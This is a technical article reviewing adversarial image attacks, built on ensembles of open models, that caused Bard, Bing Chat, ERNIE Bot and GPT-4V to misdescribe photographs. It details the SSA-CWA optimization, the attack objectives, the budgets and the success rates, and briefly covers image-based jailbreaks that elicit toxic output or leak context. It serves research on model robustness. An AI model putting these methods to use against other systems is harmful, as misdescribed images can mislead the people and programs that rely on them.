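# Adversarial images built on ensembles of open models and tested on Bard, GPT-4V, Bing Chat and ERNIE Bot, 2023–2024

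## How an image built on open models can fool a closed chatbot

A multimodal chatbot takes images as well as text and answers in text. By the autumn of 2023, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu each offered one. An adversarial image has been altered slightly, by optimization, so that a model misreads it while a person still sees the same thing. Researchers had studied such images for about ten years before these chatbots appeared, mostly on classifiers, which pick one label for a picture from a fixed list.

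The companies kept their chatbots' code and parameters secret, but comparable open models were free to download. During 2023 and 2024, several research groups made adversarial images on the open models and then uploaded them to the commercial products. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), working at Tsinghua University and the company RealAI, ran the best-known test. In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, they reported that 22% of their images led Bard to name the main object wrongly, with higher rates for three other products. If images carry over this way, keeping a model secret protects it less than its owner might hope.

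### From pixels to an answer

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. In a typical multimodal chatbot, a vision encoder turns that grid into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the picture shows. The language model uses the embedding and the user's question to write an answer word by word.

Many open systems reuse an existing encoder, often CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. To connect the encoder to the language model, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, two open chatbots from 2023, use a simple projection layer that converts image embeddings into the format of text embeddings, while BLIP-2, another open model, uses a small set of trained queries to extract the visual information.

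In all these designs the language model receives only the image's embedding, not its pixels. If altering a photograph of a panda moves its embedding close to that of a woman's portrait, the language model will describe a woman. Dong and colleagues got Bard to make this mistake. They argue that disrupting the embedding will inevitably affect the text, and this reasoning is sound for this architecture. It is less certain that Bard had this architecture, given Google's own announcements.

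### How far a pixel may move

Researchers limit how much an attacker may alter an image, because fooling a model by repainting the whole picture would prove nothing. The limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε, is the most that any colour value of any pixel may change, usually given as a fraction of the full range. At ε = 16/255, a red value of 120 may end anywhere from 104 to 136, and a value of 250 anywhere from 234 to 255, the top of the scale. This is called the ℓ∞ (L-infinity) constraint because it limits the largest single change, regardless of how many values change.

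Small changes to an image can have a large effect because there are so many values to change. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of several open models, has 150,528 color values. Optimization chooses the direction of each small change so that their effects on the embedding add up. Random noise within the same budget pushes the embedding in no particular direction.

The attacker finds those directions with the gradient, which is calculated backwards through the model and gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value would most help the attack. The standard procedure, projected gradient descent, takes a small step in those directions, resets any value outside its permitted range to the nearest limit, and repeats. If the steps raise the red value from 120 to 139, the procedure resets it to 136.

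Budgets differ between studies, which matters when comparing their results. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, allowed a change of 8 on the 0–255 scale, so a red value of 120 could move only between 112 and 128. They also tried budgets from 2 to 64 on one open model and found that image quality kept getting worse as the budget grew, while the effect on the answers levelled off. Dong and colleagues used 16/255, twice as much. Both groups call their changes imperceptible, but that description fits the smaller budget better.

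### Attacking without access

Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and black-box if the attacker sees only its outputs. Commercial chatbots allow only black-box attacks, which leaves an attacker two routes.

One way to attack a closed system is to query it many times and learn from its answers. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes such an attack on Google Cloud Vision, an online service that returned a list of concepts for any image, with a probability for each. The attack tried to remove a picture's top three concepts from the list by lowering the highest of their probabilities. In one example, the service's top concepts for a picture of camera equipment became weapon-related. The test covered 50 randomly chosen images. Black-box attacks had thus worked on a commercial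 vision system four years before the chatbots accepted images.

A chatbot gives an attacker less information because it returns sentences without probabilities. Zhao and colleagues worked around this in tests on open models that they treated as closed. They made 100 copies of an image with small random changes, submitted each one, and measured how close each answer came to the sentence they wanted. They then combined the changes into an estimate of the gradient, giving more weight to those that had helped. Against a public product, this method requires a great many uploads for every image and a practical way to make them. Qin, Ji and colleagues (2023) reported in *How Good is Google Bard's Visual Understanding?* that Bard had no programming interface in July 2023.

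The other route needs no access to the closed product until the image is finished. The attacker builds the image using gradients from an open surrogate model, then uploads it in the hope that it will transfer, meaning that it will also fool a model that wasn't used to make it. Transfer happens because models trained for similar purposes on similar pictures tend to share weaknesses, but it isn't guaranteed. Zhao and colleagues note that it depends heavily on how similar the surrogate is to the target, and an attacker has little way to judge this for a closed product. To improve the odds, attackers usually use an ensemble, building one image to fool several surrogates at once.

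### Wrong answers, chosen answers and broken rules

An untargeted attack succeeds if the chatbot gives any wrong answer, so it can call a castle anything else. A targeted attack is harder because the chatbot must give the specific answer the attacker chose beforehand, such as calling the castle a sports car. The 22% success rate on Bard is for untargeted attacks and can't be used as the rate for targeted ones.

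Neither kind is a jailbreak, in which the attacker makes the model break its maker's rules, for example by producing toxic text it would otherwise refuse to write. Images can also be used for jailbreaks. Dong and colleagues cite work on open models in which altered images triggered toxic output, made the model leak the contents of its context, or forced it to produce a chosen string. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reviews *Jailbreak in Pieces* by Shayegani and colleagues (2023), in which a single image worked with several text requests and the model, once compromised, kept giving harmful answers to later prompts.

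That review discusses the Bard result alongside the jailbreaks and presents it as a sign that closed models remain vulnerable despite their text-based safety filters. The comparison is a little misleading, because Bard's 22% counts wrong descriptions of ordinary photographs, and a filter that looks for harmful text would not be expected to block a sentence about two men when the picture shows a castle. The harm comes from what a person or another program does based on the wrong description.

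### The four products

Google launched Bard in March 2023 as a text-only chatbot. On 10 May, Hsiao (2023) announced in *What's ahead for Bard* that it had moved to PaLM 2, a newer Google language model, and would soon accept images. She wrote, "Using Google Lens, Bard will analyze the photo". Lens is Google's visual search tool, used to identify things such as plants, buildings or shoes from a picture. In a later post on uses for Lens, Google repeated that the tool would "work behind the scenes" on images in Bard prompts. The feature went live in English on 13 July, and Krawczyk and Subramanya (2023) again linked it to Lens in *Bard's latest update*.

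Google said that Bard's image input used Lens, but its announcements do not explain what Lens passed to the language model. It could have been an embedding, as in the usual pipeline, a list of labels, or a piece of text. Roboflow's *Google Bard Accepts Images in Prompts* (2023), a review by a company that sells computer-vision tools, took Google's release notes to mean that Bard was not a single multimodal model. It guessed that the labels came from Cloud Vision, the service that the 2019 query attack had fooled. The review marks this guess as unconfirmed, and the evidence for it is thin. The main evidence is that the labels Cloud Vision gave to a picture of apples could partly explain Bard's counting mistakes.

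A wrong description from Bard may reveal a weakness in Lens, a search tool connected to the chatbot, and would then be poor evidence about models that process images and text together. Lens presumably contains neural networks that turn pictures into embeddings of some kind, so an image built to disturb open encoders could disturb Lens too. A transfer attack does not require the attacker to know which component failed. Hsiao (2024) announced the product's new name in *Bard becomes Gemini* on 8 February 2024. By then users were chatting with a different model, Gemini Pro 1.0, so a later test of "Gemini" does not repeat a test of the 2023 Bard.

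**Bing Chat.** Microsoft added image input to Bing Chat on 18 July 2023, five days after Google added it to Bard. Microsoft called the feature Visual Search in Chat and said it used OpenAI's GPT-4, but didn't name a version or describe how the system handled images (*Furthering our AI ambitions*, 2023). The feature would be available to consumers on Bing's desktop site and in the mobile app (Microsoft, *Bing Chat Enterprise announced, multimodal Visual Search rolling out to Bing Chat*, 2023). On 15 November, Microsoft renamed the product Microsoft Copilot (Microsoft, 2023).

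**GPT-4V** is OpenAI's GPT-4 with image input. OpenAI claimed the capability in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 but held back public access, a delay Zhao and colleagues attribute to safety concerns. Dong and colleagues date public access to October 2023 and ran their test on October 13, so GPT-4V appears only in the second version of their paper. Bing Chat's image feature also drew on GPT-4, so the two products are not independent systems and may use closely related models.

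**ERNIE Bot.** Baidu's chatbot accepted images by September 2023, when Dong and colleagues uploaded theirs and received descriptions in Chinese. It described nearly all the unaltered photographs correctly. Their adversarial images worked on it more often than on the other chatbots, but their paper has the least information about how it works. They treated it, like the others, as a black box with unknown configuration and training data, so their study doesn't show whether it followed the usual pipeline.

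### What researchers knew by mid-2023

The clearest evidence for transfer between multimodal systems came in May 2023 from Zhao and colleagues, who worked only with open models so that others could reproduce the results. Theirs was a targeted attack. For each photograph they picked an unrelated caption at random as the answer they wanted, and had an image generator draw a picture of that caption. They then altered the photograph so that its embedding moved towards the embedding of the drawn picture. In symbols, they searched for the altered image x′ that maximizes

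f(x′) · f(t), with no colour value of x′ more than 8 away from the original,

where f is the surrogate's vision encoder, t is the drawn picture, and the dot is the inner product, a measure of how alike two embeddings are. The surrogates were encoders such as CLIP and BLIP, an earlier relative of BLIP-2. On a single graphics processor, making an image took less than a second on average.

Zhao and colleagues also tried matching the photograph's embedding directly to the embedding of the caption. This worked far better on the surrogates. With one version of CLIP, the similarity between the altered image and the caption reached 0.570, against 0.302 for the method that went through a drawn picture. On other models, however, the direct method did worse than the one using a drawn picture. They suspect overfitting, meaning that the alterations relied on peculiarities of the surrogate that other models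 did not share. Success on the surrogate is therefore a poor guide to success on the target, and later attacks on closed products have faced the same problem.

To measure transfer, they asked each open model what the image contained and scored how closely the answer matched the wanted caption, averaging over several CLIP text encoders. An answer unrelated to the caption still scores around 0.4, so the baseline is the score on unaltered photographs. The scores below are for the method with the drawn picture, first using transfer alone and then adding queries to the target.

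| Open model under attack | Unaltered photograph | Transfer alone | Transfer and queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

Zhao and colleagues report a high success rate, but their figures are similarity scores, which do not show what share of images produced the wanted answer. Transfer alone was also very uneven. It worked strongly on UniDiffuser and on BLIP, where using BLIP as a surrogate may have helped, but it barely moved the score on LLaVA and Img2Prompt. Querying the target model closed much of the gap, but that would be the hardest part of the attack to repeat on a public chatbot. In the summer of 2023, a reader could reasonably have concluded that transfer to Bard or GPT-4 was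 possible but that its strength was unknown.

The first published look at Bard itself gave little evidence of whether adversarial images could fool it. In July 2023, Qin and colleagues tested Bard on 15 kinds of visual task, with a few examples of each. Bard got all four images under the heading "adversarial sample" wrong. However, these images, all of fish, came from Tiny-ImageNet-C, a test set whose source paper deals with common corruptions such as noise and blur. It seems that nobody had optimized them against any model, and failing on a degraded image is a different fault from failing on one that an attacker has designed.

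Qin and colleagues also did not show Bard undamaged versions of the same four pictures. This makes its errors hard to interpret, because Bard also made many mistakes on clean photographs in the same study, such as denying that there was a door in a room that had one. It was better at naming things. When Roboflow asked it to label pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, its answers scored 92.8% on average on a measure that gave partial credit for near matches. Asking Bard only for the main object, and checking its answer on the unaltered picture first, was therefore more likely to separate the effect of an attack from its everyday errors. Dong and colleagues ran a test of this kind in September.

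## 2023: one image optimized against several open models

Dong and colleagues made the images they uploaded to Bard with a method first built for image classifiers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, where they tried it on 31 classifiers and then ran a small test on Bard. All six researchers also worked on the larger Bard study. They combined their own common weakness attack (CWA) with the spectrum simulation attack (SSA), which Long and colleagues had published in 2022, and named the combination SSA-CWA.

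Most of the paper is about what an attacker should optimize for when using a few surrogate models to make an image that also fools a model outside that set, a question that predates the chatbots.

### Averaging and its limits

For a classifier, Chen and colleagues take as the loss the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The attacker wants to push this down, so in what follows a low loss means that the attack is working. Ideally the attacker would minimize the average loss over every model the image might meet. In practice there are only n surrogates, and researchers had two usual ways of averaging over them. Write fᵢ(x) for the logits of surrogate i, which are its raw scores for each label before it converts them into probabilities, y for the correct label and L for the loss:

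- averaging losses: (1/n) Σ L(fᵢ(x), y)
- averaging logits: L((1/n) Σ fᵢ(x), y)

One way to attack several surrogates at once is to compute a loss for each and average the losses, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2017. Another is to merge the surrogates' scores first, so the ensemble behaves like a single classifier. This method comes from a 2018 paper led by Yinpeng Dong, who also led the Bard study. Chen and colleagues used it for all the older attacks in their comparison because it performs better. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* that attacking an ensemble improves transfer but takes more computation, since every surrogate needs its own gradient at every step.

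Researchers treat making an adversarial image as a kind of training. A network trained on too few examples memorizes their peculiarities and does badly on new ones. Similarly, an image optimized on too few surrogate models can overfit to them and transfer poorly to other models. Gu and colleagues describe evidence of this from attacks on a single model. Xie and colleagues randomly resized and padded the image during optimization, and their images transferred better but did slightly worse on the surrogate itself. Zhao and colleagues suspected the same overfitting when they matched photographs directly to captions.

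Adding surrogates should help, as adding training data does, but an attacker can use only a few. Averaging their losses also lets the surrogate with the steepest loss dominate. Suppose one surrogate has the loss (x − 0.1)² and another has 100(x − 0.5)². Their average is lowest at about x = 0.496, where the second surrogate's loss is about 0.002 but the first's is still 0.16. An image made this way works well against a closed model that resembles the second surrogate and much less well against one that resembles the first. Chen and colleagues say older methods did poorly when only one surrogate resembled the target because the others outweighed the information it provided.

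### Flat surfaces and nearby optima

To find something better to aim for, Chen and colleagues approximate the loss of each model, seen or unseen, near its own best point. Let pᵢ be the local optimum of model i that lies closest to the image x, meaning the nearby image at which that model's loss is lowest. Let Hᵢ be the Hessian at that point, the table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction. Then

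L(fᵢ(x), y) ≈ L(fᵢ(pᵢ), y) + ½ (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ).

The first-order term is zero because the slope is zero at an optimum. The attacker tries to make the right-hand side small on average over all the models that might be given the image.

The first term is the loss each model would have at its own optimum. Chen and colleagues do not try to reduce it, citing proofs that the local optima of neural networks are nearly as good as the global one. Those proofs concern a network's weights during training, whereas x is an input image, so they support this step only loosely. The attack still lowers the loss itself.

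That leaves the second term, which an attacker cannot calculate for a closed model. Chen and colleagues bound it:

E[(x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ)] ≤ E[‖Hᵢ‖_F] · E[‖x − pᵢ‖²].

Here E is the average over models. ‖Hᵢ‖_F, the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and it summarizes the curvature in one number. ‖x − pᵢ‖² is the squared distance from the image to the model's optimum. To keep the bound small, the image should lie where the loss surfaces are flat, and it should be close to each model's optimum. Chen and colleagues call a point with both properties a common weakness of the ensemble, and they add that this is a matter of degree.

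Flatness matters because the closed model's loss surface will not line up exactly with the surrogate's. For example, if one surrogate has the loss 100(x − 0.2)² and another has (x − 0.2)², both reach zero at x = 0.2, so an attacker who looks only at the loss has no reason to prefer either. If the closed model's loss has the same shape as the surrogate's but its optimum is shifted by 0.1, its loss at x = 0.2 is 100 × 0.1² = 1 in the sharp case and 0.01 in the flat one. Doubling the shift to 0.2 quadruples these losses to 4 and 0.04, which is why the bound uses squared distance.

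The example assumes that the closed model is as flat as the surrogate. More generally, the argument holds only if flatness and closeness among the surrogates carry over to models that the attacker has never seen. For flatness, Chen and colleagues rely on earlier work that links flat optima to better generalization in training. For closeness, they prove a result for a simple case in which the models' optima are scattered in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud around a common centre. In that case, tightly clustered surrogate optima are evidence that the optima of other models cluster too. The proof does not show whether the optima of a commercial product belong to the same cloud.

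The bound also relies on Chen and colleagues' assumption that the covariance between a model's curvature and its distance from the image is zero. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise together, and the average of a product equals the product of the averages only when it is zero. Chen and colleagues argue intuitively that curvature and distance can be treated as independent, because curvature describes the shape of the surface and distance describes how far it has shifted. They do not measure the covariance.

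The bound can fail when curvature and squared distance to the optimum have a positive covariance, meaning that sharper models tend to have optima farther from x. Suppose half of the models have a curvature of 200 and an optimum 0.1 away from x, while the other half have a curvature of 2 and an optimum exactly at x. The true average of the second term is ½(200 × 0.01) + ½(2 × 0) = 1. The bound multiplies the average curvature by the average squared distance, which gives 101 × 0.005, or about 0.5.

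A negative covariance between curvature and distance looks more likely than a positive one, judging by another proof in the same paper. There, Chen and colleagues write the displacement from the image to a model's optimum as the inverse of the Hessian multiplied by the gradient, so for gradients of similar size, a sharply curved model has a closer optimum. The assumption that curvature and distance are independent is therefore doubtful, but if it failed in this way, the inequality would still hold, only more loosely.

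In the later paper *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues call the theoretical foundation of ensemble attacks underexplored. They split the error in transfer into vulnerability, diversity and a constant, whereas the bound behind CWA has no separate term for diversity.

### The step in the wrong direction

CWA uses one operation for each of the two aims and repeats both, for ten rounds in the main experiments. The first operation is for flatness. Reducing the Frobenius norm directly would need third derivatives, which take too much computation for images. Chen and colleagues instead adapted sharpness-aware minimization, which Foret and colleagues devised in 2020 for training networks, to work with the limit on how much any colour value can change.

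In each round, the attacker first calculates the gradient of the averaged loss and moves every colour value a short step in the direction that raises the loss, which makes the attack worse. The attacker then works out how to lower the loss. In the main experiments, the first step was one fifteenth of the perturbation budget, or about one level on the 0–255 scale. This procedure reduces the most that the loss can rise within a short distance of the current image.

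For the two surrogates with optima at 0.2, moving 0.1 away from the optimum raises the sharp loss by 1 and the flat loss by 0.01. A direction calculated from that worse position therefore pushes strongly against sharp minima and hardly at all against flat ones. Chen and colleagues found that an uphill step that is too large cancels the progress of the forward step, while one that is too small reduces the method to its other component.

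### Visiting the surrogates one at a time

The second operation is for closeness. The attacker would like to reduce the distance from the image to each surrogate's optimum, but has no direct way to compute the gradient of that distance. Chen and colleagues replace it with another bound, which uses only the surrogates' gradients gᵢ at the current image:

(1/n) Σ ‖x − pᵢ‖² ≤ −(2M/n) Σ gᵢ · gⱼ, with the second sum taken over all pairs of surrogates.

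M is the largest squared norm among the inverse Hessians. The derivation starts from the point where the ensemble's average loss is lowest. The gradients there sum to zero, so the sum of their squared lengths equals minus twice the sum of their pairwise dot products. Raising that second sum towards zero shrinks the gradients, and with them the distances. In practice, the attacker should look for points where the surrogates' gradients have similar directions.

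The attacker moves the image against the gradient of each surrogate model in turn, computing each gradient after the previous move. The total displacement after the last surrogate gives the direction of the actual update to the image.

This differs from averaging because the image moves after each surrogate's gradient step. With two surrogates and a step size β, the second gradient is approximately g₂ − βH₂g₁, which adds the term β²H₂g₁ to the total displacement. Over random orderings of the surrogates, this term averages β²(H₁g₂ + H₂g₁)/2, and H₁g₂ + H₂g₁ is the gradient of the dot product g₁ · g₂. The image therefore drifts towards places where the two gradients agree, and the attacker doesn't have to compute a second derivative. Averaging gradients taken at the same position produces no such term. Chen and colleagues took the idea from work by Nichol and colleagues (2018) on meta-learning,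 the training of networks that adapt quickly to new tasks.

They make one change, dividing each gradient by its length so that a steep surrogate cannot dominate the others. They show that the procedure then raises the cosine similarity of the gradients, which measures only their agreement in direction. The change fixes the problem in the averaging example above, but it also weakens the connection with the theory. At the exact minimum of two surrogates' average loss, their gradients are equal and opposite, so the cosine similarity is −1 whether the two optima are close together or far apart.

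Two other parts of the theory fit the algorithm imperfectly. M depends on the inverse of the Hessian, so it grows as the surfaces become flatter, and the first half of the method therefore weakens the bound that justifies the second. The proof about cosine similarity holds as β shrinks towards zero, but the experiments used β = 50. On a 224 by 224 pixel image with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, one step of that length changes the values by a root mean square of about 33 levels out of 255, before the reset that keeps them within 16. The theory explains where the method came from, but the case for using it has to rest on the experiments.

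CWA combines the two operations by taking the uphill step on the averaged ensemble and then the downhill steps on one surrogate at a time. Chen and colleagues usually added momentum, a running total of earlier update directions that keeps the image from changing direction at every round.

They also checked whether CWA achieves what the theory requires. Plots of the loss around the finished images show flatter surfaces and closer optima than those from momentum with averaged logits. The gradients also agree slightly more, with average cosine similarity rising from 0.185 to 0.193 among the surrogates and from 0.024 to 0.032 between surrogates and unseen models. Values this close to zero mean that the gradients are still almost perpendicular, so if closer agreement is what makes the images transfer, a very small increase has a large effect.

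### What SSA adds

SSA tries to reduce overfitting by varying the image. Any picture can be separated into components of different spatial frequency, with low frequencies carrying broad areas of tone and high ones carrying edges and fine texture. SSA randomly changes these components, turns the result back into a picture, and calculates the gradient on that altered copy. It repeats this for many copies and averages the gradients, which favors changes that help the attack across many versions of the frequency content.

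Long and colleagues called this "model augmentation" in the title of their paper. Gu and colleagues explain the term through earlier work by Lin and colleagues on transformations that leave a model's loss nearly unchanged. Such a transformation followed by the model acts like a slightly different model, so each altered copy serves as an extra surrogate that the attacker did not have to find. However, Chen and colleagues note that ensembles derived from existing models, as these are, usually do less well than ensembles of separate models.

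The extra copies make the attack slower. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, a complete attack using momentum with averaged logets needed 10 gradient calculations per surrogate, and CWA with momentum needed 20. SSA needed 200 and SSA-CWA needed 210, which fits 20 copies at each visit to a surrogate plus one plain gradient for the uphill step. The measured times were 0.8 seconds for momentum alone, 1.8 for CWA with momentum, 18.5 for SSA and 26.3 for SSA-CWA. Compared with SSA, CWA adds little computation, and all of these times are short for an attacker who needs only one good image.

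### Thirty-one classifiers

The main experiment used 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, with ε = 16/255. Four of the ensemble's six surrogates were ordinary ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers. The other two, a ResNet and an XCiT (a type of transformer), had been through adversarial training, in which developers include adversarial images in the training data so that the model learns to resist them.

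Chen and colleagues then tested the images in untargeted attacks on 31 other systems: 16 ordinary classifiers, 8 adversarially trained ones and 7 that used some other defence. SSA-CWA succeeded more than 99% of the time on most of the ordinary classifiers. It reached 100% against four defences that resize, compress, coarsen or add noise to the picture, and 97.5% against DiffPure, which uses an image generator to clean the picture before classifying it. However, all five defences were applied to a ResNet-50, and the ensemble also contained a ResNet-50. Having such a close relative of the target in the ensemble made these attacks considerably easier.

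The results on adversarially trained models are better evidence for CWA itself. On the largest XCiT tested, momentum with averaged logits succeeded on only 19.8% of images. The ensemble included a smaller XCiT trained in a similar way, but averaging made little use of it. CWA reached 72.0% on the same model with the same six surrogates, even without momentum.

When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with just the four ordinary ResNets, CWA with momentum reached only 18.2% on that XCiT. So CWA makes much better use of a relevant surrogate, but the ensemble still has to include one.

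The paper's appendix includes results for the four-ResNet ensemble and, separately, for the full ensemble at a quarter of the budget. The selected results show how much the success rates depend on the conditions. All figures are percentages of images that the target misclassified.

| Target classifier | SSA, four ResNets, ε = 16/255 | SSA-CWA, four ResNets, ε = 16/255 | SSA-CWA, six surrogates, ε = 4/255 |
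|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| VGG-16 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 77.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 94.9 | 97.4 | 32.0 |
| Swin-S (transformer) | 84.2 | 80.7 | 24.2 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 81.4 | 71.7 | 23.4 |
| XCiT-L12 (adversarially trained) | 26.0 | 22.6 | 18.8 |

When the surrogates were all ResNets, SSA-CWA beat the other attacks on the ordinary classifiers most like the surrogates, but SSA alone did better on the three ordinary transformers in the test and on seven of the eight adversarially trained models. Chen and colleagues nonetheless write that SSA-CWA still beats the other attacks in this setting. Adding CWA seems to have tied the images more closely to the ResNet family, which is the kind of overfitting it was meant to prevent. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, SSA-CWA fooled the transformer targets less than a quarter of the time, even with a transformer among the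 surrogates.

Combining the two halves of CWA also helps less consistently than the theory suggests. Without momentum, the uphill step alone succeeded on 98.0% of images on ResNet-152 and the model-by-model steps alone on 95.3%, but the two together succeeded on only 89.1%. On the large XCiT, the combination did best, at 72.0%, compared with 67.1% for the model-by-model steps and 20.5% for the uphill step. Momentum removed most of the drop on the ordinary models, and Chen and colleagues accept that it has become a basic component of attacks like theirs.

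Chen and colleagues also compared CWA with loss averaging on object detectors, which find and label things in a picture. With each method, they optimized a visible patch against two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, and pasted it into test pictures. They then measured the mean average precision of eight detectors, including those two. A lower score means that a detector detects objects less accurately. The loss-averaging patch reduced the mean score across the eight detectors to 31.48%, and the CWA patch reduced it to 9.85%.

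The averaged patch cut YOLOv3's score to 8.08%, compared with 34.17% for the patch made on YOLOv5 alone, so the optimization must have drawn a good deal on YOLOv3. This does not quite fit Chen and colleagues' suspicion that the averaged patch relied almost entirely on YOLOv5, which they based on its resemblance to the YOLOv5 patch. Averaging did worse, but probably for a more complicated reason than one detector dominating the optimization.

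### The first test on Bard

Bard had no list of labels and gave no probabilities, so the attack needed a different loss. Chen and colleagues turned to vision encoders, taking three as surrogates: a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), CLIP and the encoder from BLIP-2. They searched for the image x that maximizes the average over the encoders of

‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖²,

where x₀ is the original photograph and f(x) is the embedding of the altered one. This pushes the embedding away from where it started, in whatever direction is easiest. Zhao and colleagues had pulled embeddings towards a chosen picture, whereas this attack has no destination and is therefore untargeted.

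The test used 100 photographs chosen at random from the same competition set, with the same settings as the classifier experiment. Chen and colleagues sorted Bard's failures into misdescription, blindness and refusal, which they illustrate with examples but do not define in the text. Misdescription matters most for the later study because Bard then describes something other than what the photograph shows. In a refusal, Bard declines to answer. Blindness is the least clear, but the word suggests that Bard answered as if it could not see the picture or what was in it.

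The counts below are out of 100 images, so they are also percentages.

| Outcome | SSA-CWA, ε = 16/255 | SSA, ε = 32/255 | SSA-CWA, ε = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdescription | 12 | 20 | 28 |
| Blindness | 27 | 36 | 38 |
| Refusal | 4 | 1 | 4 |

At 16/255, SSA alone produced 16 cases of blindness and 2 refusals, both lower than the figures for SSA-CWA.

Chen and colleagues report that CWA raised misdescription by 8 percentage points over SSA, from 20 to 28 at the larger budget, and call this a large margin. That is too strong for a test on 100 images, because two equally good attacks, each tried on its own random sample of 100 photographs, would differ by 8 or more about one time in five. Using the same photographs for both attacks would make the comparison somewhat firmer. Chen and colleagues also call the refusal rate of SSA-CWA substantially higher, but the difference, 4 against 1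 or 2, is two or three images.

The larger budget also calls for caution because a change of 32 levels is often visible in smooth areas such as sky or skin. Dong and colleagues later reported 22% for Bard at 16/255, which should be compared with the result here at the same budget, only 12% for misdescription.

The table also doesn't include Bard's answers to the unaltered photographs. Bard made mistakes on ordinary photographs in the summer of 2023, as Qin and colleagues had found, so some of the 12 misdescriptions, and some of the cases of blindness and refusal, could have happened without the attack. The figures therefore give the share of altered images on which Bard failed, which may be higher than the share on which the attack caused the failure.

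The Bard test was a late addition to a paper about classifiers and detectors. It was run no earlier than 13 July 2023, when Bard began to accept images, and Chen and colleagues refer readers to Dong and colleagues' September study as their follow-up with more results. By the time Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published the paper at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, its abstract presented the attack on Bard as proof of practical effectiveness. The strength of that evidence depends on which failures are counted. At 16/255, Bard gave a wrong description of only 12 of the 100 images, but it failed in some way on 43 if no image was counted under two types of failure.

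## September and October 2023: the tests on Bard, Bing Chat, ERNIE Bot and GPT-4V

Bard had accepted images for two months when Dong and colleagues tested it from 10 to 15 September 2023 with adversarial images made in two ways. Earlier, Zhao and colleagues had attacked only open systems, and Chen and colleagues had run a small trial on Bard without a baseline on clean images. Dong and colleagues included that baseline, compared the two kinds of adversarial image, and uploaded the more successful kind to Bing Chat and ERNIE Bot. They posted their paper on 21 September and added GPT-4V in a second version dated 14 October.

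Both kinds of image came from SSA-CWA, which optimizes one image against several surrogate models. One kind was optimized to change the image's embedding, and the other to change the sentence a chatbot would write.

### Pushing the embedding away

The image embedding attack reuses the objective of the earlier Bard trial and the same three vision encoders, ViT-B/16, CLIP and the one from BLIP-2. Starting from the photograph x₀, the attacker looks for the image x that maximizes

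Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x₀)‖², with no colour value of x more than ε away from its value in x₀.

Each term is the squared distance between two embeddings. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers and the photograph's was (1, 0). Moving it to (0, 1) would score 2 and moving it to (−1, 0) would score 4, so the optimization would favor (−1, 0), regardless of what a picture with that embedding showed. Possibly no ordinary picture has that embedding. The language model still produces an answer, which may name a definite wrong object or be vague. This difference came up again when Dong and colleagues compared products.

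At the start, the image is still the original photograph, so the objective, the distance between its embedding and the original's, is zero. Because this is the lowest possible value, the gradient is also zero, and plain gradient steps would not change the image. SSA avoids this problem by calculating gradients on randomly altered copies, whose embeddings already differ slightly from the original's.

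The three distances are also on different scales. An encoder whose embeddings are ten times as long as another's can contribute a hundred times as much to the sum. CWA limits this imbalance by rescaling each surrogate's gradient.

### Raising the probability of a chosen sentence

The text description attack uses whole open chatbots as surrogates: BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, a version of BLIP-2 that its developers trained further to follow instructions. The attacker picks a prompt q and a sentence y that does not describe the photograph, then looks for the image x that maximizes

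Σᵢ log Pᵢ(y | x, q), with the same limit on each colour value.

Here Pᵢ(y | x, q) is the probability that surrogate i gives to the sentence y, given the image x and the prompt q. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the image, the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. If the tokens of a four-token sentence have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.25, the sentence has a probability of 0.01, and the logarithm is about −4.6. Raising the probability of the least likely token from 0.1 to 0.8 raises the logarithm to about −2.5.

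The gradient of this quantity passes back through the language model and then the vision encoder, so the finished image depends on the peculiarities of both.

Dong and colleagues made this attack targeted because a photograph has many correct descriptions. A classifier has one correct label for each picture, so lowering that label's probability far enough guarantees a wrong answer. But a chatbot that can no longer write "a panda sitting on the grass" can still write "a giant panda eating bamboo". If an attacker cuts the first sentence's probability from 0.30 to 0.01, the lost 0.29 shifts to other sentences, most likely other true descriptions. If the attacker instead raises one false sentence's probability to 0.60, all the true descriptions together have at most 0.40. The embedding attack avoids this problem because its formula contains no text.

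*Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a later survey of attacks on generative models, gets the goal backwards by describing it as raising the probability of a "ground-truth target sentence". Ground truth normally means the correct answer, so an image optimized that way would make the chatbot more accurate.

The text description attack is targeted, since the attacker builds the image to elicit a chosen sentence, but Dong and colleagues scored it, like the other attack, by whether Bard got the main object wrong. Its success rate therefore doesn't measure how often Bard repeated the chosen sentence.

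### One hundred photographs on Bard

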